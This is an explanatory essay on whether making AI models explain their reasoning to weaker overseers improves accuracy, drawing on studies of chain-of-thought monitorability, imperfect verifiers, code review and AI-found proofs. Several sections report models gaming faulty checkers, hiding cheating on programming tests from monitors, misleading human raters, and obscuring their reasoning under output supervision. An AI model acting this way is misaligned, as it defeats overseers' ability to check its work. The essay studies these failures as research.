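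In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words as it solved Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, without training it further. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Without the restriction, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers, about seven times per problem on average.

Switching languages may help because some ideas are easier to express in one language than in another. The model sometimes used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", and another can suggest that a definition is still to come. The English word is also a single token, while each Chinese equivalent takes two. A reader who knows both languages might find the mixed sentence clearer.

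But restricting the model to Chinese raised its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues think the model answered these questions better in Chinese but still switched to English out of habit.

They then trained a small add-on network to predict which language switches would help. Using it to block harmful switches and force helpful ones raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the exam questions, although the gains varied widely between tests. This suggests that mixing languages sometimes helps the model's reasoning and sometimes harms it.

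Blocking words may also lower accuracy on its own. If the model is about to write "undefined" and can't, it has to continue with a less likely word. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the drop in accuracy. A model that had learned to reason only in Chinese might not have this problem.

Restrictions can also help by making a model reason in a language it handles better. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models did better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when they could reason only in Latin or Chinese script. West and colleagues' tandem-trained model improved for a similar reason.

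The effect of restricting reasoning to one language depended on the language and the problems, and text in one language isn't always easier to follow than text in two. These experiments therefore don't show that clear reasoning is generally less accurate.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that wrote in its own shorthand. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In the standard version of the test, a model can keep notes for later in the game.

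In one game, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, the changes it planned to make to two coloured mechanisms. In another, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

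This shorthand is very different from o3's repeated words. Someone who knows the game can work out what it means, much as someone who knows algebra can read an equation. The shorthand might help Astra and an expert keep track of a complicated plan but make the plan harder for a beginner to check.

ARC Prize didn't test whether the shorthand improved Astra's play. To find out, researchers could have Astra play the same games while keeping its notes in ordinary English. They would need to allow longer notes, because a strict length limit could force the English version to leave out information.

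Astra's notes also don't contain everything it uses to play. It scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting in the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, and 98.6% in a version that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The gap resembles the loss from short notes in Liu's experiment, although the two versions differ in more than one way. ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning, so even someone who understood every note might not know why Astra chose a particular move.

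### Why developers may not want to reward clear reasoning

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". He doesn't mention shorthand, but gives three other reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other models, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions.
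- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning.

OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what its models write in their chains of thought. Pachocki explains that a model trained only on the results of its reasoning has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention while it reasons. If developers also judged the reasoning, the model might learn to make it look acceptable.

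A reward for writing clearly could create the same problem, because it would act directly on the chain of thought. DeepSeek's language reward is a mild example because it only counts words, but a reward for convincing a weaker overseer would create a stronger incentive to hide doubts and mistakes. A developer could avoid this by leaving the chain of thought alone and training a separate model to rewrite it, as Kim and Lee did with their translator.

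## When does the benefit disappear?

A weaker reader can help train a stronger model to reason better only if it accepts sound solutions more often than flawed ones. The benefit also disappears if the stronger model makes very few errors, or if it can write a convincing explanation whatever its reasoning was. Training can make the model worse if the reader rejects its best methods or approves of the wrong things. With enough training data, the model may do better without having to be clear.

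### Why a demand for clarity might only get in the way

Suppose a model could solve a type of problem by 100 methods, and a weaker reader can follow 30 of them. Asking the model to be clear limits it to those 30, so its best clear method can't be better than its best method overall. The model can still use its best method if the reader can follow it, but otherwise has to use a worse one.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) state this formally for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They compare all the classifiers a learner could choose with the subset people can interpret. The lowest error rate in the subset is never below the lowest in the full set.

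Training rarely finds the best classifier, because a learner sees a limited number of examples and may choose a classifier that fits them by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a classifier's error rate into two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set the learner chooses from, and the estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse one. Restricting the set can lower the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer classifiers that fit by chance. It can't lower the approximation error and may raise it, so the restriction helps if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

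The invented figures below show how the result can depend on the amount of data.

| | Any method | Clear methods only |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 10% | 13% |
| Estimation error with few examples | 12% | 5% |
| Total with few examples | 22% | 18% |
| Total with 100 times as many examples | 11.2% | 13.5% |

The last row assumes that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as in a standard bound. The demand for clarity lowers the error rate by 4 points when there are few examples but raises it by more than 2 points when there are many.

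Lee and colleagues' Qwen model learned faster when another model had to finish its solutions, which fits the reply. Their Llama model ended up 5 points behind correctness-only training, which fits the original argument. To test this explanation, researchers would have to repeat both kinds of training with different amounts of data.

A restriction can also make a good method harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a short list of conditions, such as "fever and cough, or rash and no fever, or headache and stiff neck". People can read a rule like this, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient procedure can always find a good one. An efficient procedure exists if the learner may write the same rule as a much longer list of conditions. Similarly, a model might need to find a solution in an untidy form before it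 can write a clear one.

This analysis assumes that the set of interpretable classifiers is fixed in advance. But in a prover-verifier game, the verifier keeps learning, so the set of acceptable solutions changes during training.

### How a reader changes what training rewards

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 attempts right, 40 by sound reasoning and 20 by luck despite a flaw, such as squaring 3 in the Shawna problem. Training on correctness alone rewards all 60, so a third of the attempts it rewards are flawed.

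Now suppose that a right answer earns a reward only if a reader also accepts the solution. Among solutions with right answers, the reader accepts 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones. Training then rewards 36 sound solutions and 8 flawed ones, so the flawed share of rewarded solutions falls to 18%.

The reader may find some sound methods hard to follow. If 15 of the 40 sound solutions use such methods and the reader accepts only 30% of those, then 23% of all the solutions it accepts are flawed. The difficult methods make up 37.5% of the sound solutions but only 17% of the sound solutions that earn a reward.

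Rewarding fewer flawed solutions doesn't raise accuracy immediately, because the flawed solutions had the right answers too. It helps if the flawed methods fail on new problems, as squaring would if Aliya were 4. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that the model goes on to use each method as often as training rewarded it, and that the difficult methods solve every new problem, the other sound methods 80%, and the flawed methods 30%.

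| Which right answers earn a reward | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40 | 20 | 33% | 68% |
| 90% of sound, 40% of flawed | 36 | 8 | 18% | 77% |
| The same, but only 30% of those using difficult methods | 27 | 8 | 23% | 71% |
| The same, but none of those using difficult methods | 22.5 | 8 | 26% | 67% |
| 60% of sound, 60% of flawed | 24 | 12 | 33% | 68% |

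In the last row, the reader accepts both kinds equally often, so its checking doesn't reduce the share of flawed solutions. If there are S sound and L lucky solutions, and the reader accepts a fraction *a* of the sound ones and *b* of the lucky ones, the flawed share of accepted solutions is bL / (aS + bL). For a given S and L, this share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so a stricter reader helps only if the strictness reduces *b* by a larger proportion than *a*.

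The proportion of lucky solutions in this example is realistic. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model check solutions by three other models and found flaws in 20–40% of those with right answers. When they trained a small model for correctness only, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed at about 30%, as we would expect from the example.

They then trained a small critic to find the first error in a solution, and gave a lower reward to solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error. A model trained this way averaged 54.8% on six tests of mathematics, programming and science, compared with 51.0% after training that rewarded only correct answers.

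This is some of the best evidence that a smaller reader can make a solver more accurate, but the critic may not have been a *weaker* solver. It had about an eighth as many weights as the model it judged, but it came from a newer generation of models, was trained on a larger model's labels, and had access to the right answers. It also judged whether each solution was sound, not whether it was easy to follow.

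The solver's reasoning also seemed to improve. On a 2024 mathematics competition, 7.1% of its correct answers had flawed reasoning after training with the critic, compared with 15.5% after correctness-only training. On multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier, the figures were 42.0% and 45.7%. The model that judged the reasoning had also labelled the critic's training data, so the solver may partly have learned to satisfy that model. People who checked 60 solutions from each version found flaws in 9 after training with the critic and 15 after correctness-only training.

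### When the reader can't tell good work from bad

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse how a checker's mistakes affect training. They define J as the share of good solutions the checker accepts minus the share of bad solutions it accepts. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of good solutions and 40% of bad ones has a J of 0.5. Their theory predicts that training makes bad solutions rarer when J is positive, has no consistent effect when J is zero, and makes bad solutions more common when J is negative.

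Researchers tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. In the theory, a checker that is only slightly better than chance slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives similar results for a range of error rates. When the checker wrongly rejected 5% of good programs and wrongly accepted 5% of bad ones, the model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892. The score was 0.869 with 30% errors of each kind and 0.781 with 50%, where the checker is no better than a coin toss. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

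The reader's mistakes in these experiments were random, but a real reader tends to repeat the same mistake. A reader who is right about most solutions may still fall for one trick every time. J is then positive overall but can be negative for solutions that use the trick, so training could make the trick more common.

A reader can also be too critical. Before Ding and colleagues trained their critic, it caught 98% of flawed solutions, but 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Small models often flagged solutions over minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. After training, the critic caught 91% of flawed solutions, and about 13% of the solutions it flagged were sound. It also produced a better solver than the untrained critic did.

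### When the best method is beyond the reader

In the fourth row of the table, the reader rejects every solution that uses a difficult method. It removes the best reasoning along with most of the bad reasoning. Although a smaller share of the rewarded solutions is flawed, accuracy on new problems falls to 67%, slightly lower than with no reader.

The harm from rejecting the difficult methods depends on how much better they are. If they solved only 80% of new problems, like the other sound methods, rejecting them would do little harm. A weak reader is therefore most likely to hold back an explainer that has found much better methods than the reader knows.

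Training may reduce the variety of methods even without a biased reader. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the good method that a model uses most often at the start eventually replaces the others. A reader who prefers familiar methods would probably speed this up, because those are likely to be the common ones.

### When there are too few errors, or nothing sound to reward

Suppose a much better explainer makes 100 attempts, of which 95 are sound, 2 are lucky and 3 are wrong. The same reader, who accepts 90% of sound solutions and 40% of lucky ones, reduces the share of correct answers that are lucky from 2.1% to 0.9%. Any gain in accuracy would therefore be small.

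The reader's rejections also become less informative because there are far fewer flaws to find, even though the reader hasn't got worse at judging solutions. In the original example, among solutions with right answers, the reader rejected 4 sound ones and 12 lucky ones, so three-quarters of the rejections were deserved. Now the reader rejects 9.5 sound solutions and 1.2 lucky ones on average, so only about one in nine rejections is deserved.

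Rad and colleagues' formula for the speed of learning gives a similar result. The share of bad attempts, p, falls at a rate proportional to J × p²(1 − p)² / σ, where σ is the spread of the rewards. If this reader is the only source of rewards, p falls about 19 times as fast, in percentage points, when half of the attempts are bad as when 5% are.

The formula also gives a rate of zero when every attempt is bad. Training can make a good method more common only if the model sometimes uses it, so a reader can't help with problems that the explainer never solves soundly.

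Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning can still be useful early in training. When Ding and colleagues treated these solutions as wrong from the start, the model ended up better than when it was trained only for correct answers, but it improved more slowly at first. They therefore gave sound solutions a score of 1, these flawed ones 0 and wrong ones −1, and trained the model towards solutions that scored above the average for the same problem.

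With 10 sound, 20 lucky and 70 wrong attempts, the average is −0.6, so training encourages the lucky solutions. With 60 sound, 20 lucky and 20 wrong, the average is 0.4, so training discourages them. In the original example, with 40 sound and 40 wrong, the average is 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages them. A reader's objections to flawed reasoning therefore start to discourage it only once the model produces more sound attempts than wrong ones.

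### When the explanation comes after the reasoning

An explanation written after the reasoning comes too late to improve that attempt. It might still help in training if the reader's verdict determines the reward for the reasoning as well as the explanation, and if flawed reasoning leads to a worse explanation.

Suppose a model privately squares 3 to get Shawna's age, then writes that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya. The reader accepts the explanation, so training rewards the squaring. If the model hides the flaws in all 20 lucky solutions this well, the reader accepts 90% of them, the same rate as for the sound ones. Training then rewards 36 sound solutions and 18 flawed ones, so a third of the rewarded solutions are again flawed.

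Something similar can happen even when the model reasons before answering. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems using a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning, including correct steps, and then give a negative number. It did this even without any reward for how its reasoning looked.

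In a similar experiment with programming, a judge gave the model's reasoning 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.8 out of 4 for coverage, which measures how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. A weaker reader could have followed every sentence without learning why the model wrote the program it did.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump to a right answer, apparently because the model had memorized it. It proposes scoring the reasoning against a marking scheme for each problem. Writing these schemes required a strong model and some manual checking, so the method would be hard to use on problems that current models can't solve.

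### When the reader approves of the wrong thing

So far, the reader has judged only solutions with the right answer. Without an answer key, the same reader might also accept 16 of the 40 wrong solutions. Training would then reward 36 sound solutions, 8 lucky ones and 16 wrong ones, so 40% of the rewarded solutions would be unsound, compared with 33% with the answer key alone. If the model learned to make all its unsound solutions as convincing as its sound ones, the figure would rise to 60%.

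In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and the computer programs they wrote. They reported that the training barely made the models more accurate, but people accepted their wrong work more often. Models rewarded for correct work did become more accurate, and misled people much less.

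This evidence is now in doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Training a model only for approval still gives it an incentive to exploit a reader's weaknesses, as OpenAI's prover did when it was rewarded only for persuading the verifier. But the study by Wen and colleagues doesn't reliably show how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

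Rewarding agreement can cause a milder version of this problem. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* describes training that rewarded a model when three listener models, given part of its reasoning, reached the same answer, even if that answer was wrong. This lowered average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for another. Adding separate training on the right answers turned the losses into gains of 1.8 and 1.5 points, but correctness-only training raised accuracy by about 3 points.

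Even a reward for sound steps can go wrong. Ding and colleagues rewarded each solution according to the share of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was sure of. Accuracy rose at first, then stopped improving. The steps it left out were probably the ones where a reader's objections would have helped most.

People can also adapt to what they know about an audience, for example by moving towards its views. Explaining to a reader helps the explainer more when the only way to win the reader's approval is to be right.

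### Should developers train the chain of thought?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far better than checking only its actions. Pachocki argues that developers could lose this advantage if they also rewarded how the reasoning looks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that rewarding a model for reasoning in a certain style, or for avoiding offensive content, might make its chain of thought a less faithful record of how it reaches decisions. Even showing chains of thought to users could pressure developers to make them look safe.

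Developers can avoid this by training only the explanation that people read, but then, as with Kim and Lee's translator, the reader's objections can't improve the reasoning.

The separation may not be complete, either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training only a model's output can change its reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And if safe-looking reasoning tends to come before safe-looking outputs, rewarding the outputs also reinforces that reasoning. In the same ways, a model trained to write sound explanations might learn to reason more soundly, but it could equally learn to hide its mistakes.

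Other researchers think developers should train models to have informative chains of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on a reader's opinion. For each problem, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. A chain of thought gets a higher reward the more likely it makes its own output, compared with the average across the group. If an output has an 80% probability after its own chain of thought and averages 20% across the group, the reward is the logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4, before an adjustment for length. If the output is equally likely after every chain of thought, the reward is zero. A second rule discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, because otherwise it could invent a private code.

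The model tested had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating. It passed the tests it could see, but only 11.2% of its programs also passed a hidden test. After the new training, 48.6% did. When the model still cheated, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it 37.4% of the time, up from 1.4% before the training.

Anwar and colleagues say this training can work by revelation, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, or by replacement, where it reasons and behaves differently. Only replacement can raise accuracy, so the large increase in working programs suggests that some replacement occurred. But the researchers had chosen a model that cheated most of the time, so it had unusually large gains available. The training also used the model's own probabilities to supply the reward, so it didn't involve a weaker reader.

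A reward of this kind may also reduce accuracy. In the earlier study, GPT-OSS-120B got 81.6% of graduate-level science questions right when trained with it and 91.4% when trained with an ordinary reward for the task. The gap disappeared when the prompt explained how the scoring worked and how to exploit it, with 90.0% right under this reward and 89.8% under the ordinary one. With that prompt, the model copied its answer into its reasoning more often, but a judge found deliberate attempts to game the score in only about 1% of cases.

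Leaving the chain of thought alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, as the model that gave negative numbers showed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that training only for correct answers sometimes makes reasoning more informative, but that this depends heavily on the training data. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three training methods that put pressure on the chain of thought to be shorter, and finds that they don't always make the reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor.

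The risk that a model learns to hide its reasoning probably depends on whether it can honestly earn both the reward for a right answer and the reward for satisfying the reader. If sound reasoning is the easiest way to earn both, the model gains nothing by hiding it. But if cheating earns the reward for the answer and the reader objects only to visible cheating, the model does best by cheating and leaving it out of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that supervising the reasoning could make models safer, and that a large enough improvement might justify a small loss of monitorability. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its chain of thought.

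## What do weaker reviewers contribute besides catching errors?

Reviewers who know less than the author can make work simpler and help more people understand it, and authors may take more care when they know a review is coming. Studies of code review at Microsoft and Google describe several benefits besides catching errors. In 2026, researchers rewrote AI-generated proofs in simpler and sometimes stronger forms, but people did most of the rewriting, and nobody measured whether the models got better at reasoning.

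### Code review

In code review, a programmer shows a proposed change to colleagues before adding it to the program. The colleagues may be excellent programmers, but they usually know less about this change than the person who wrote it.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. People mainly wanted reviews to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and led to alternative solutions.

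Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Google through 12 interviews, a survey of 44 people and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Google had introduced reviews largely so that developers would write code that others could understand. According to an online summary of the study, also called *Modern code review*, people expected reviews involving new team members to teach and to maintain norms, and reviews by other teams to act as gatekeeping. So a reviewer who knows less may be there partly to learn.

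The averaging program, which drops a pupil's lowest score but still divides by the original number of scores, shows how these benefits differ.

| Effect of the review | Example | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a defect | A colleague notices that the program divides by three after dropping a score | The program |
| Simpler code | A colleague suggests making a list of the remaining scores and averaging that | The program, and how easily others can change it |
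| Shared knowledge | A colleague learns that the program ignores the lowest score | The colleague's understanding |
| Preparing for the review | The programmer works through an example before showing anyone the code, and finds the fault | The programmer's own work |

Only the last row shows the author doing better before a reviewer responds. This effect is hard to measure from review logs, because they start when the author asks for a review and leave out any faults the author fixed beforehand. Researchers could measure it by telling a random half of programmers that a colleague will review their code, then counting the defects in everyone's first submission. They would also need to record how long each programmer worked, since those who expect a review may just work longer.

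Reviewers can help less when a change is large. A course text, *Modern Code Review*, advises keeping changes below 200 to 400 lines and review sessions below 60 to 90 minutes. It cites a 2025 study of 212,687 proposed changes in which 66–75% of the defects that reviewers found were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. That figure alone doesn't show that reviewers miss more in larger changes, because it also depends on how many changes of each size the study included. But an AI agent can write thousands of lines at once, and a reviewer who can't follow them has little chance to simplify the code or learn from it.

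### Rewriting an AI's proof

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 11, the first three do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers believed no method could lower the exponent. They held a similar belief about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. They had used both hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

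Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. The exponents fall only to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n², and the algorithm has enormous hidden overhead, so the result matters more for theory than for practice.

Anthropic had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It developed the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then spent their effort on understanding and improving what it had found:

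- The model's proof gave an algorithm that relied on random choices. The authors showed how to do without them when the inputs are whole numbers.
- The model had invented its own way to connect the problems to its new algorithm. The authors used connections that other researchers had already proved, which made it easier to see what else the algorithm could speed up.
- They replaced specialised algebra with an explanation that non-experts could follow, and added missing references to earlier work.
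- They extended the algorithm to answer questions that arrive one at a time, and used this to refute parts of three more conjectures.

In this case, people who had not found the proof improved it in ways beyond catching errors. But they were leading experts in the field, so the case provides little evidence of what a much weaker reader could contribute.

The authors also left out slightly faster algorithms they had generated with Claude, because these were much more complicated. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, went further and accepted weaker exponents to get a simpler proof. The algorithm must calculate selected entries in a large table. In their version, each entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product of its own. The pool is small compared with the number of entries, so the algorithm can reuse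 most of its work.

This resembles the legibility tax, because the clearest proof doesn't give the strongest result. But a mathematician can publish the clear proof and keep the complicated one, while a model trained to be clear may lose the ability to find the complicated one. Karingula and Lovett also used many AI agents to look for simplifications, so the clearer version was partly the work of AI.

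Other researchers have divided the work in similar ways. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a decades-old problem about finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the first algorithm and the authors replaced parts of it with simpler ones. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) completely rewrites one of the model's arguments, simplifying it with methods from the rest of the paper.

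In all these papers, the final proofs were better than the models' first versions. None of the papers tested whether simplifying a model's proof made the model more accurate on the next problem, or whether a model would have found a better proof if it had expected to explain it to someone.

### Giving people's explanations to a model

In one case, a model strengthened a result after researchers showed it a draft of their paper. In *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions*, Bernstein, Fleischmann and colleagues (2026) studied networks of one-way links, where adding links and junctions can shorten long routes. They proved that in some networks with n points, some routes still take at least about n^(1/56) steps unless the additions are large. A larger exponent would be a stronger result.

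GPT-6 Astra raised the exponent to 1/26 after a long exchange with the researchers, who also gave it an early draft. A later model produced a computer-checked proof. Bernstein and colleagues kept the weaker result in the paper because its proof is cleaner.

The draft may have helped the model take the result further, but people wrote it, so the model would have benefited from reading an explanation rather than writing one. The long exchange or the extra computation could also have helped. A fairer test would give one copy of the model a rough version of a proof and another copy a clear version, with equal computation and no further help. Testing the effect of *explaining* would require a third copy that rewrites the rough version clearly before continuing.

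Vassilevska Williams ran a small experiment on what a written account can add. Years earlier, she and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the approach Claude later used. They wanted to refute the three related conjectures, not solve 3SUM, and their formulas didn't work. She gave Akmal's 2023 notes to two public Claude models, together with published papers that included a suitable formula. Both models refuted the conjectures within half an hour, and a second prompt led them to the main algorithm behind the 3SUM result. Without the notes, neither model refuted the conjectures in three attempts.

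She ran each model only once with the notes, and the notes supplied the central idea. The experiment therefore shows that the idea was useful to another solver, but not that explaining it clearly made any difference or that writing the notes helped Akmal.

### A checker that doesn't need to understand

Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on why the proof works or which of its ideas matter. Lean is an extreme kind of weaker overseer, since it can check a proof it could never have found.

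Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that two independent checkers accepted it.

A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work, to read the proof. Because Lean can check it, the agents didn't have to make it short or memorable. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but that is a much smaller job than reading the proof.

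Checking every step can also reveal mistakes that expert readers missed. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announces a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the formal version in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Finding these errors made the proof more reliable, just as finding a defect in code review makes a program more reliable.

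Writing for Lean might also improve the writer's reasoning. An author who has to justify every step can't skip a faulty one, much as self-explanation helps students notice gaps. If models benefited in this way, the reader would not need to understand anything. Researchers could train one model on Lean proofs and another on ordinary solutions to the same problems, then compare how accurately they solve new problems without Lean.

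People still want human explanations of proofs that a computer has checked. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, another central assumption about hard problems, came with a Lean proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote follow-up proofs that prioritized simplicity over the best bounds. It recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study the proof.

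AI proofs can be slow to read. In *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*, Landymore (2026) reports that mathematicians were struggling to follow OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes working through an AI solution to one of their own open problems. This took long enough to delay other projects, and the researcher wasn't sure that reading the proof had improved their intuition.

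### What a real gain would mean for developers

Developers already have some reasons to pay for clear explanations. Anthropic offered Alman and Vassilevska Williams compensation for their work on the 3SUM proof, and other researchers can now build on the version they wrote. But if making the model itself write clearly lowers its accuracy, a developer that does this risks falling behind competitors that don't.

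Training a model to be clear can lower its accuracy, but the loss would be smaller if explaining its work also improved its reasoning. Suppose a model scores 80% when trained only for correctness. Training it to be clear rules out some good methods, which lowers its score by 6 points, but having to explain its work improves its reasoning enough to add back 4. The clear model then scores 78%, so the developer gives up 2 points instead of 6. If the improvement added 7 points, the model would score 81%, and developers would want the training even if they didn't care about oversight.

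It also matters whether the accuracy gain comes from the model or the reviewer. If accuracy rises because reviewers catch errors, the developer has to pay for a review every time the model does a new task, whereas training that makes the model itself more accurate is a one-time expense that benefits the developer whenever people use the model.

Even if explaining to a weaker overseer improves a model's reasoning, the overseer might not get all the clarity it needs. A developer interested only in accuracy would stop making the model clearer once that no longer improved its answers, even if a weaker overseer still couldn't follow them. And if explaining to an equal, or to nobody, worked just as well, the developer could have the model write private explanations in whatever form helped it most. Competition would then encourage developers to have models explain their reasoning, but not in a form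 that a weaker overseer can check.
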